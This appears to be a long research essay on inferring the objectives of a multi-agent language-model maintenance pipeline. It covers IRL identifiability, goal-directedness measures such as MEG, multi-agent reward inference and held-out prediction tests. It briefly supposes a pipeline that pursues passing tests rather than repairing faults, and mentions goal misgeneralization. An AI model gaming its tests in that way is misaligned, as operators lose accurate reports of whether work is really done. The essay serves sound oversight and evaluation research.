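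Adversarial IRL, which trains a network to distinguish the model's behavior from the logged behavior, is designed to prevent this by learning a reward for states and a shaping term separately. Gleave and Toyer give conditions under which it recovers the state reward up to a constant. One condition is that a chain of states must connect every pair of states, where each state in the chain and the next can both follow directly from the same state. The maintenance pipeline doesn't meet this condition, because a new plan always leads to a patch, so a state with a new plan and a state with a new patch never follow from the same state. An observer could add 10 to the reward of every new plan and subtract 10/γ from the reward of every new patch without changing the predictions, and so can't learn from the logs how much the pipeline values plans compared with patches.

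Some rewards differ only in situations that never appear in the logs. "Repair the fault" and "pass the tests" are such a pair if every logged test was correct. This ambiguity matters more for prediction than shaping does, because the two rewards will favor different actions when a test is wrong. The same gap in training data can leave a system with a goal its developers didn't intend, which is called goal misgeneralization.

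### Rewards and the procedures that pursue them

So far the observer has assumed that the pipeline pursues its reward well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a system by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The pair fits the system if p(R) = π, where π is the system's policy.

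They call p a "planner", but for the maintenance pipeline p would describe how the planner component, executor, critic and controlling program together turn an objective into patches. "Decision procedure" is a less confusing name.

For any policy and any reward, some decision procedure produces that policy from that reward, because a procedure can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. At least three simple pairs of reward and procedure therefore fit any pipeline. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the procedure ignores it. The second uses Rohin Shah's trick of giving a reward of 1 to whatever the pipeline does and 0 to everything else, with a procedure that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is −1 for whatever the pipeline does and 0 for everything else, and the procedure always takes the action with the lowest immediate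 reward.

A sensible description can be reversed in the same way. If "wants the import to work, and is good at getting what it wants" fits the pipeline, so does "wants the import to stay broken, and reliably does the opposite of what it wants". Both predict the same patches in every situation, so even someone who knew the policy perfectly couldn't tell which was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Applying p to R yields the policy in one step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs above add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. A realistic account of a system's goals and biases would probably be longer. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone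 could invent one in which the realistic account was very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. Dennett's intentional stance makes such an assumption, because it starts by treating the system as rational. The assumption seems reasonable for predicting a pipeline that doesn't change, since the descriptions it rules out would have made the same predictions.

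The choice between descriptions matters more when the operator upgrades the pipeline. If the executor gets a more capable model, the first description predicts better repairs, while the second predicts more broken imports, provided that greater capability means maximizing the reward better. Better repairs after the upgrade would be some evidence for the first description. But this inference assumes that the upgrade improved the procedure and left the reward unchanged, and the theorem implies that the observer can't learn this from behavior alone.

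### What internal messages add

An observer of a pipeline can see more than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes. The logs may contain the plan, the options the planner rejected and the critic's reasons. If the observer treats these messages only as more behavior, the theorem still applies, because a procedure that ignores its reward could have produced them too.

Messages are more useful as evidence about the procedure. Suppose the pipeline installs a patch that loses customer records. We can't tell from the patch alone whether the pipeline had a false belief or gave the records a low weight. A false belief is the likely explanation if the plan predicted that no records would be lost. A low weight is more likely if the plan listed the loss as acceptable.

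A stated reason may not have determined the patch, but an observer can test whether it affected the executor. Suppose the plan gives speed as the reason for a short patch. The observer can delete that sentence, send the rest of the plan to the executor and compare the new patches with the old ones. If they don't change, the sentence probably had no effect on the executor, though it might still describe what led the planner to its choice. The controlling program's code gives its part of the decision procedure exactly, so only the steps inside the model calls remain open to several interpretations.

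### Changing the environment

Observing a system in several environments can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching optimal behavior under all possible transition probabilities. Nobody can observe a real pipeline under all of them, but an operator can make a few useful changes to its environment, such as switching off the test server or including a mistaken test.

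Changing the discount factor can also help. In the shaping example, suppose the operator tells the components that the program will abort half of all runs after testing, with no patch installed. If an aborted run earns nothing more, testing now has an expected total of −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3 under R. Installing at once earns 5, so under R the pipeline would usually skip the tests. Under R′, testing has an expected total of 9 + 0.5 × (−2) = 8, so the pipeline would still test. A few dozen runs could show which prediction is right. However, a version of R′ that also subtracts 10 when a run aborts would again lead to the same prediction as R, so the observer has to decide beforehand whether aborting can have its own reward.

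Replacing one agent in a multi-agent system changes the environment for the rest. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) proves that observing agents in different groups can reduce the ambiguity from reward shaping. If each agent appears in two groups that change the consequences of its actions in sufficiently different ways, the observer can recover each agent's reward up to a constant. One extra agent can be enough to form these groups. For the maintenance pipeline, this would mean running the same planner with two critics that respond differently to its plans.

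None of these experiments settles the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because all of them assume that the observer knows how rewards lead to actions.

### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

That assumption is usually at least slightly false. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much this matters for three common assumptions: that the system acts optimally, that it chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, and that it maximizes causal entropy. It finds that a very mild error in the assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

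In the draft-patch example, suppose R is the true reward, but the component that decides whether to test looks only one step ahead. It compares −1 for testing with 5 for installing, so it always installs immediately. An observer who assumes that it considers the whole run will conclude that installing a tested patch is worth at most 6, although it is worth 8. If the operator then changes the prompt so that the component does consider the whole run, the pipeline will start to test, contrary to the observer's prediction.

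Repeated mistakes also mislead inverse reinforcement learning, and pipelines are prone to them because the same model receives the same prompt every time. Suppose the executor forgets to update the documentation in 20 runs out of 20. If the observer assumes independent slips with a 10% chance each, this record has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the observer will instead fit a reward that penalizes updating the documentation. The observer could check this by adding a reminder to the prompt. If the executor then updates the documentation without doing worse at anything else, forgetting was probably the better explanation.

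### Missing memory and the three-round limit

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the logged state contains everything that affects the next action. Suppose that after a rejection, the program passes on the critic's reasons only if they are short enough, which happens half the time. The planner writes a new plan if it receives the reasons and resends the old one if it doesn't. If the logs omit these messages, the planner appears to choose between the two plans at random, and the fit assigns them equal value.

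Armstrong and Mindermann mention the general remedy of including the whole history in the state. States that detailed hardly ever recur. A pipeline is easier to study than a person in this respect, because a component that starts afresh on each call can respond only to the text it receives, apart from random sampling. A log of every input therefore contains everything its policy depends on. The observer still has to summarize those inputs with a few features, and a poor summary brings the problem back.

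The stopping rule can mislead an observer in another way. The program stops after three rejections, so no run of the maintenance pipeline has a fourth round. An observer who doesn't know the rule might model the end of each failed run as a choice between stopping and continuing. If all 200 failed runs stop at that point, the fit will keep raising the reward for stopping, since no finite reward makes the predicted probability of stopping exactly 1. The pipeline would then seem to strongly prefer stopping. Adversarial IRL can make the opposite error. Gleave and Toyer note that it leaves out the state that a run ends in, so it can't learn any reward for having finished.

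In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) developed a method that infers preferences and hard limits together. They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with two simulated travelers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. They gave the method ten unlabeled paths from each traveler, mixed together. The method grouped the paths by the preferences that best explained them, then looked for cells that both groups seemed to avoid because entry was forbidden.

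It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither traveler had any reason to visit. Similarly, an observer who sees no fourth round can't tell from that alone whether the program forbids it, the components avoid it, or three rounds were always enough. The maintenance pipeline's code shows that the program forbids it, so the observer should include the round count in the state and treat a fourth round as unavailable. Raising the limit to five would then show what the components do when they can continue, which would be better evidence of whether they prefer to stop or keep going than any number of runs under the old limit.

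### One reward or one for each component

The grouping method assumes that each path comes from one traveler. In a pipeline, different components make decisions within the same run, so the observer has to choose how to divide up those decisions.

The simplest approach is to fit one reward to the whole pipeline, treating it as a single decision-maker whose next action is whatever the next component produces. This requires no theory of how the components interact. But if the planner's outputs favor speed and the critic's favor safety, the fitted reward may be a compromise that describes neither component, and the observer may end up modeling their disagreements as noise.

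Multi-agent IRL fits a reward for each component. How good an action is for the planner then depends on what the critic will do, so the observer has to assume something about how the components respond to each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis's identification results assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses better actions with higher probability, given how the others behave, and none could do better by changing its policy alone.

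Their model also allows an agent to care about the others' rewards. With n agents, agent i acts on

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ r_k,

where r_i is its own reward and the sum covers the other agents. If λ_i is 0, the agent is selfish, and if λ_i is negative, it benefits from harm to the others. When every λ_i equals n − 1, all the agents have the same total reward. A joint reward for three components is therefore the special case in which every λ is 2. Estimates well away from 2 would count against a single objective, as long as the rest of the model was right.

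There are reasons to doubt that the maintenance pipeline would be in equilibrium. The model assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and care about others to the same degree whatever group they are in. The pipeline's planner may never have seen the critic's prompt, and neither component learns from earlier runs, so nothing pushes them toward an equilibrium. Components that developers have trained together may come closer to one. Villin and Dimitrakakis also propose a method that doesn't assume equilibrium. It first estimates the agents' policies, then infers rewards using a prior assumption about how close to optimal those policies are. They report accurate results in simulated games, including one in which antisocial cooks share a kitchen.

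An and Du (2026) object in *DIML* that multi-agent IRL can also confuse what agents want with what the rules reward. They infer the rules instead. Their method assumes that each agent gradually updates its estimate of each action's payoff, and it searches for payoffs that would explain how the agents' choices change over time. They prove that, under their model of choice, the method can identify differences between payoffs. They tested it on simulated agents facing road tolls, subsidies for public goods and similar schemes.

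A critic that approves every short patch because it was prompted to could easily be mistaken for one that prefers short patches. But a pipeline's operator can usually read the prompts and the program, so they have less need to infer the rules. The method also relies on agents that learn as they interact, so it would suit records from joint training better than the logs of a pipeline whose components are fixed.

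### Experiments on language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could recover a known reward. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the models before this training, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic output in each pair higher. The fitted reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the base model uses to represent a text.

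The reward from the smaller model matched toxicity labels 84.15% of the time, and the one from the larger model matched them 88.52% of the time, slightly better than the original reward. In a simpler demonstration with 500 short sentences, the fitted reward identified over 90% of the target cases, but its ranking of the sentences had a correlation of only 0.40 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

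These results probably overstate what the logs alone revealed. The pairs were chosen by toxicity, so the fitted reward could learn to detect toxicity even if the model's training had mostly rewarded something else. Recovering the original reward would also mean reproducing its mistakes, so a fitted reward that predicts the labels better than the original hasn't necessarily recovered it. A harder test would use unsorted outputs and check whether the fitted reward predicts what the model writes when avoiding toxicity conflicts with another goal.

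Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, check predictions on held-out cases. They gave models scenes in which someone has privately rated something, such as a friend's cake, from one to five stars and must now comment on it. The model chose among eight remarks, including "amazing" and its negation. They then estimated how much weight its choices gave to being informative, to being kind, and to appearing to care about both. On held-out data, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. The fitted weights therefore carry information, though random weights are a fairly weak baseline.

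Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they had for people in an earlier experiment. This suggests two components with the same model but different role prompts could have quite different fitted rewards. In a separate set of training runs, the choice of base model seemed to affect the weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. An operator who changes the model behind a component should therefore fit its reward again, even if the prompt stays the same.

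Both experiments concern single models, and the multi-agent methods above were tried on simulated agents. It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a reward to the logs of a whole language-model pipeline. A first attempt could use the same short list of checkable outcomes as a consistency test. In ordinary maintenance these outcomes nearly always improve together, so the most informative runs would be those in which a mistaken test, a failed test server or a different critic makes them diverge.

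## Does one objective describe the system better than several?

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward for any set of logs, even those of a program that follows a fixed rule and has no goal. To find out whether the reward is useful, an observer has to compare it with other descriptions of the same behavior, including ones with no goal and ones with several, such as one for the planner and one for the critic.

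### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. A device description gives the system's response to each input directly, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for it. Newton's laws predict a falling stone more easily than the goal of reaching the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature". For the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the agent description "it wants to win" is much shorter than the device description, which is a huge list of numbers.

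Each kind of description covers many hypotheses, so Orseau and colleagues average over them. If x stands for the system's inputs and y for its actions, the average for devices is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x),

where d is a particular device and w_d is its prior weight. M_g is the same kind of average over goals. If the two kinds start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

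They tested this on paths through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device picks its direction based on its last move and the contents of the square in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from random slips. The table gives −ln P, where P is the probability each description assigns to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

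| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but assuming a goal still predicted the route better than any simple rule did. The random path shows a weakness of the comparison, which gave the device description a probability of 92% even though guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description.

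On another path, the system headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. The device description scored 64.5, an agent with a single goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3, where lower is better. An observer who considered only the first two descriptions would have concluded, with odds of about 10¹² to 1, that the system had no goal. A pipeline in which the critic takes over from the planner halfway through a task could likewise look purposeless to an observer who considered only single goals.

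The model gives the system a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing its goal at step t. If the system never changes its goal, allowing for a change worsens the score by at most ln(t + 1) after t steps, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. A switch among four goals at step 20 worsens the score by about 4.4, and the new goal has to predict the later steps well enough to make up for that. Orseau and colleagues therefore still count a system as an agent if it changes its goal, as long as it does so rarely.

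### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with random choice, rather than with a device, as a way to predict decisions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), counts a decision as directed at a utility function U to the extent that assuming the decision optimizes U helps predict it.

A system can pursue a goal skillfully or clumsily, so they build a model policy for every level of expected utility that the system could reach. Each is the most random policy that reaches its level, an idea they take from maximum causal entropy IRL. Let Π_U be the set of these policies and π the system's real policy. Then

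MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum covers the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, and |D| is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the model policy gives a high probability to what the system does, and subtracting the second removes the score an observer could get by guessing. The result is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

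Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or its right, each half of the time, and goes toward it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies approach the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β is 0 for random choice and grows with skill. The model predicts the mouse best when this probability is 0.8, so β = ln 2. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always went toward the cheese, its MEG would be 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

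MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling U or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, which avoids the scaling problem of maximum-entropy IRL. Reversing the sign of U doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A policy that chooses at random scores 0, and so does any policy whose decisions can't affect U. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a longer run can score higher simply because it provides more evidence.

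To compute MEG for a series of decisions, an observer starts with some β and works backward from the end of the run to find the model policy, much as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The observer then updates

β ← β + α (E_π[U] − E_β[U]),

where α is a step size and the two terms are the expected utilities of the real policy and the model policy, and repeats until β settles. In the mouse example, the real policy has an expected utility of 0.6. Starting from β = 0 with α = 1, the first update gives β = 0.6, and the model approaches the cheese 77% of the time. The next gives 0.66 and 79%. The score has a single peak as β varies, so this always converges on the right answer.

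If the observer doesn't know which utility function to test, the algorithm also searches over a family of them, for example by adjusting the weights of a neural network that computes U. This search can miss the best-fitting function, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require the observer to run other policies in the system's environment, so logs aren't enough. For the maintenance pipeline, a copy of the company's code and tests could serve as the environment.

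### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried their algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where an agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent an extra square toward it. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment made policies worse by adding more and more random moves. Both versions of the score fell almost to zero, as they should. But at a random-move rate of 0.1, the score for the environment's actual reward was already only 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best reward the search found. This is probably because the random moves were just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas the model policies seldom make serious mistakes unless β is low. A pipeline whose executor often makes errors where they do the most damage could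 get a low score for the same reason, even if its goal were clear.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well on a reward, a system's success on it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The score for the actual reward did fall overall, though it rose slightly from three squares to four. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behavior better than the reward it was optimal for. In the first row, the actual reward scored higher than any reward the search found, so the search must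 have missed a better one.

### When the planner and the critic take turns

Suppose each night the maintenance pipeline either installs a patch at once or holds it for another day of testing. For ordinary code, the planner usually prevails, and the pipeline installs the patch at once with probability 0.8. For billing code, the critic usually prevails, and that probability is 0.2. Requests are split evenly between the two kinds of code.

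If the utility function depends only on when the patch goes in, the pipeline either prefers to install at once, prefers to wait, or has no preference. Each case predicts the same probability of installing at once for both kinds of code. The pipeline installs at once in half of all runs, so the best prediction is 0.5. This is no better than guessing, so MEG is 0.

Now let the utility function depend on the kind of code as well. It is 1 if the pipeline installs an ordinary patch at once or holds a billing patch, and −1 otherwise. Like the mouse, the pipeline gets the better outcome with probability 0.8 in both contexts, so MEG is 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent follows instructions, the observer has to include the instruction among the utility function's variables, or they will miss most of the goal-directedness.

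An observer could describe this result with one objective, "be quick, except with billing code", or with two, the planner's goal in half of the runs and the critic's in the other half. Both descriptions make the same predictions for these requests and get the same score. MEG can therefore show that an objective that doesn't depend on context is too simple, but not how many objectives the pipeline has.

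An objective that depends on both context and outcome can never fit the observed runs worse than one that depends on outcome alone, because the first kind includes every utility function of the second kind. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as the day of the week, would not worsen the fit either. If fit on the observed runs were the only standard, the most complicated objective would always do at least as well as the simpler ones.

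Fitting a separate objective to each kind of request can produce a high score even when the decisions are random. Suppose a pipeline decides by coin toss, and the observer has 20 runs, two for each of ten kinds of request. For about half of the kinds, both runs will have the same outcome, so an objective fits them perfectly and scores 0.69 nats per run. The average over all 20 runs is about 0.35 nats, almost twice the score of the real pattern in the billing example. On new runs, the predictions from these objectives are wrong half of the time. Even if the observer gives them 75% probability instead of certainty, the average score on new runs is −0.07 nats, worse than guessing.

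A complexity penalty can detect this without new runs. One common penalty subtracts ½ ln n nats for each number the observer fits to n runs, or 1.5 nats when n is 20. In the billing example, the context-dependent objective needs one more number than the fixed one and gains about 20 × 0.19 = 3.9 nats, which is more than the added penalty. The ten objectives for the coin-tossing pipeline need nine more numbers than a single objective, which adds a penalty of 13.5 nats, but they gain at most about 7 nats.

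Testing on held-out runs leads to the same conclusions in both examples and doesn't require the observer to choose a penalty. It is also safer when the observer has tried many ways of dividing up the requests and kept the best one, because this penalty doesn't account for the search. However, it leaves fewer runs for fitting. MacDermott and colleagues mention complexity penalties, but they mainly avoid trivial objectives by restricting which variables the utility function may depend on.

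### Where the system ends

The choice of those variables can change the score a great deal. Suppose the executor chooses among eight patches, only one of which is correct, and picks the correct one half the time. If the observer treats this as a choice among eight options, MEG for correctness is 0.41 nats. If the observer records only whether the patch was correct, the executor looks like a coin toss, and MEG is 0.

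Adding a component also changes the score. If a reliable critic rejects every wrong patch and the executor gets three attempts, the pipeline installs a correct patch in 7 out of 8 runs. When each run's outcome is recorded as correct or incorrect, the pipeline scores 0.32 nats, although the executor inside it scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum possible score if the utility function can depend on the policy's own actions. Such a goal is as uninformative as the lectern's. Leaving a system's own actions out of its utility function would avoid this, but in a pipeline, one component's actions are part of another's environment, so which actions to leave out depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. "The executor seeks the critic's approval" is an informative hypothesis when the critic is outside the boundary. If the critic is inside,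 its approval is one of the system's own actions, and a high score for seeking it means little.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on an observer's choices about where the system ends, what counts as causing its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adapting. It cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on how the person is using it. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, gives a similar example. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so by the paper's definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process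 that created it is an agent.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for a pipeline. An operator deciding whether to rewrite the critic's prompt needs a boundary between the critic and the rest. Someone who only wants to predict which patches will appear on the server can put the boundary around the whole pipeline. Each boundary suits a particular question, though neither is the true one, and once the observer has fixed the boundary, the score depends on how the system behaves. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers could choose between frames by their predictive power.

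### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples modify the mouse in the grid.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the grid contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random can't be told apart from one looking for cheese, and that the definition is too permissive. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem already covers this case, because a mouse that can't affect whether it gets cheese scores 0 however it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. This is true, but MEG measures evidence of a goal, and a mouse's behavior in a grid without cheese provides no evidence that it wants cheese. Similarly,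 when the test server is down, the maintenance pipeline can't make the tests pass, so its behavior that night can't show whether it has that goal.

The problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or only to claim it, or simply to stop being hungry. Each added condition gives a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to tell such goals apart. The CliffWorld result supports their doubt, since the best-scoring reward was narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. MacDermott and colleagues could answer that an observer can swap the cheese for another piece and see what the mouse does. Tests like this would separate any two goals that predict different behavior in some grid the observer can build. But they wouldn't produce a complete list of the goals worth testing, and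 for a pipeline that list could be very long.

Rajcic and Søgaard's third problem involves two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and move simultaneously. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. Game theory can handle such loops by assuming the mice are in equilibrium, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

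A pipeline is easier in this respect because its components usually act in turn. The planner's message in round two depends on the critic's verdict in round one, so a diagram that shows each round separately has no loop. The observer can also hold the critic's policy fixed and treat it as part of the planner's environment. Alternatively, the observer can treat all the components' decisions as one policy, since MEG allows several decisions to share a utility function. The published algorithms, however, assume that every decision takes the full current state into account, which isn't true when the planner and critic receive different messages.

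Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well a modeling framework fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues say something similar when they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The two sides mainly disagree about how big a concession this is. Dennett would say that the fit is an objective fact, even though an observer chose what to fit. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every score depends on those choices, but some choices are better than others because they lead to better predictions of held-out runs. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings, and for safety they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations.

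### Looking inside the components

If behavior leaves so much undetermined, a model's internal workings might help. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because a system needs to plan ahead to collect them. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio.

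For language models, they used a rough analogy. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on math problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, while others had sparse training, in which they learned from only one randomly chosen token per text. They then trained a classifier to predict which kind of training a copy had received from its activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. On models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, the classifier gave the highest probability of sparse training to those that had learned from one token per text, a lower probability to those that had learned from ten, and the lowest to those that had learned from all of them.

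The classifier had therefore found a trace of the training method that carried over to new data. This doesn't by itself show that it had found goal-directedness, because learning from a single token of a math solution doesn't obviously make a model pursue anything. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence as preliminary.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera used activations instead of weights, so this result doesn't refute theirs. The difference matters for a pipeline whose planner and critic are calls to the same network, since their weights are identical and only their activations can differ.

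*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and representational evidence by judging an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. Under this approach, an executor that edits the wrong file because it misread the plan would not count as pursuing a different goal.

### Finding the agent without being given a boundary

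MEG and inverse reinforcement learning both start with a system that someone has already identified. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to identify the agent and its policy at the same time. They first trained a network to collect food in a 15 × 15 grid. A second system, starting from that network's weights, then observed another agent heading for an edge of the grid while a decoy moved at random. Its input did not label which of the two was the agent. Its task was to predict the next state of the grid by assuming that something resembling the food-collecting agent was acting in it.

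After about 35 episodes, it could imitate the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walk and almost as well as the original. It could do this only by ignoring the decoy, so it had in effect detected the agent. Kuhn and colleagues note that they haven't tested grids with several genuine agents, or cases where the agent it starts from has a very different design. A pipeline would raise both problems, because each component may look like an agent, and so may the whole pipeline.

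### Is a group of models more than its members?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests whether a group of language models forms an integrated whole or is just a collection. He had groups of ten play a game in which each member names a number and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The members can't see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better if they take on different roles.

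One of his tests uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V_t be the group's error in round t and X_k,t the guess of member k. The score is

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_{t+1}).

A positive score means that the state of the group predicts its next state better than the members' separate contributions can explain.

Suppose, for example, that a planner and a critic each vote yes or no at random, V is whether they agree, and V always stays the same in the next round. V then predicts its next value perfectly, which counts as 1 bit, while neither vote alone predicts anything, so S = 1. Now suppose that their random votes always match, V is the vote they share, and V again stays the same in the next round. Each vote then predicts the next V perfectly, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence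 in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that information the members share can make the score negative even when the group also has information that no member has alone.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 models in each of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the rules. In the second, they also received personas with names, occupations and personalities. In the third, they received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other members might do. After correction for bias, the scores were significantly above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling the groups and doesn't identify particular groups as collectives.

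A different test measured how well the guesses of three members together predict the group's next error. Their predictive value was clearly above zero only in groups told to think about the others. Even in those groups, three members predicted no more than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the stability to members aligning in pairs rather than to a more complex structure. The three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Across groups, neither the information members shared nor the information available only from members taken together predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Three other capable models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

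A system can be more than the sum of its parts without having one objective. The groups that received only the rules passed the test for joint information yet showed little coordination toward the target. Riedl also points out that such joint structure occurs in very simple systems, including models of how diseases or ideas spread. Conversely, a pipeline whose components all have the same goal and information may get a negative score, although a single objective describes it perfectly.

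His results come from a single game whose players never exchange messages, and most of his measures cover only two or three members at a time. The maintenance pipeline would be hard to test the same way. Each run has at most three rounds, and the components carry over no memory, so an observer would have to pool many runs of similar requests to estimate how one round predicts the next.

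## When does an attributed objective predict behavior in new situations?

An objective can summarize a pipeline's past runs better than any rival description and still be of little use to the operator, who mostly wants to know about future runs. Those runs may involve an unfamiliar kind of fault, fewer allowed attempts, or a different critic. A high MEG score doesn't guarantee that the objective will predict them, because the score can change when the conditions do.

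### Testing an objective with a new critic

In a held-out test, the observer should write down a probability for each possible outcome before looking at the new runs. Holding back a random fifth of the logs is an easy test, since those runs contain the same kinds of request and the same components as the rest. Harder tests include holding back every request about time zones, raising the limit from three rounds to five, or changing the model behind the critic.

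A common score for such predictions is log loss, where lower is better. It is the same −ln P that Orseau and colleagues used for paths through a grid. Suppose the maintenance pipeline chooses between a quick patch and a well-tested one, and installs the quick one in 80% of runs. The observer concludes that it prefers quick patches and gives them a probability of 0.8. On more runs of the same kind, the average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for giving each patch a probability of 0.5, as with the mouse that went toward the cheese 80% of the time.

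The operator then installs a new critic, and the share of quick patches falls to 50%. The average loss becomes 0.5 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.2) = 0.92, so the objective predicts worse than guessing. It would beat guessing only if the share were above about 66%. About 40 runs would usually be enough to notice the problem.
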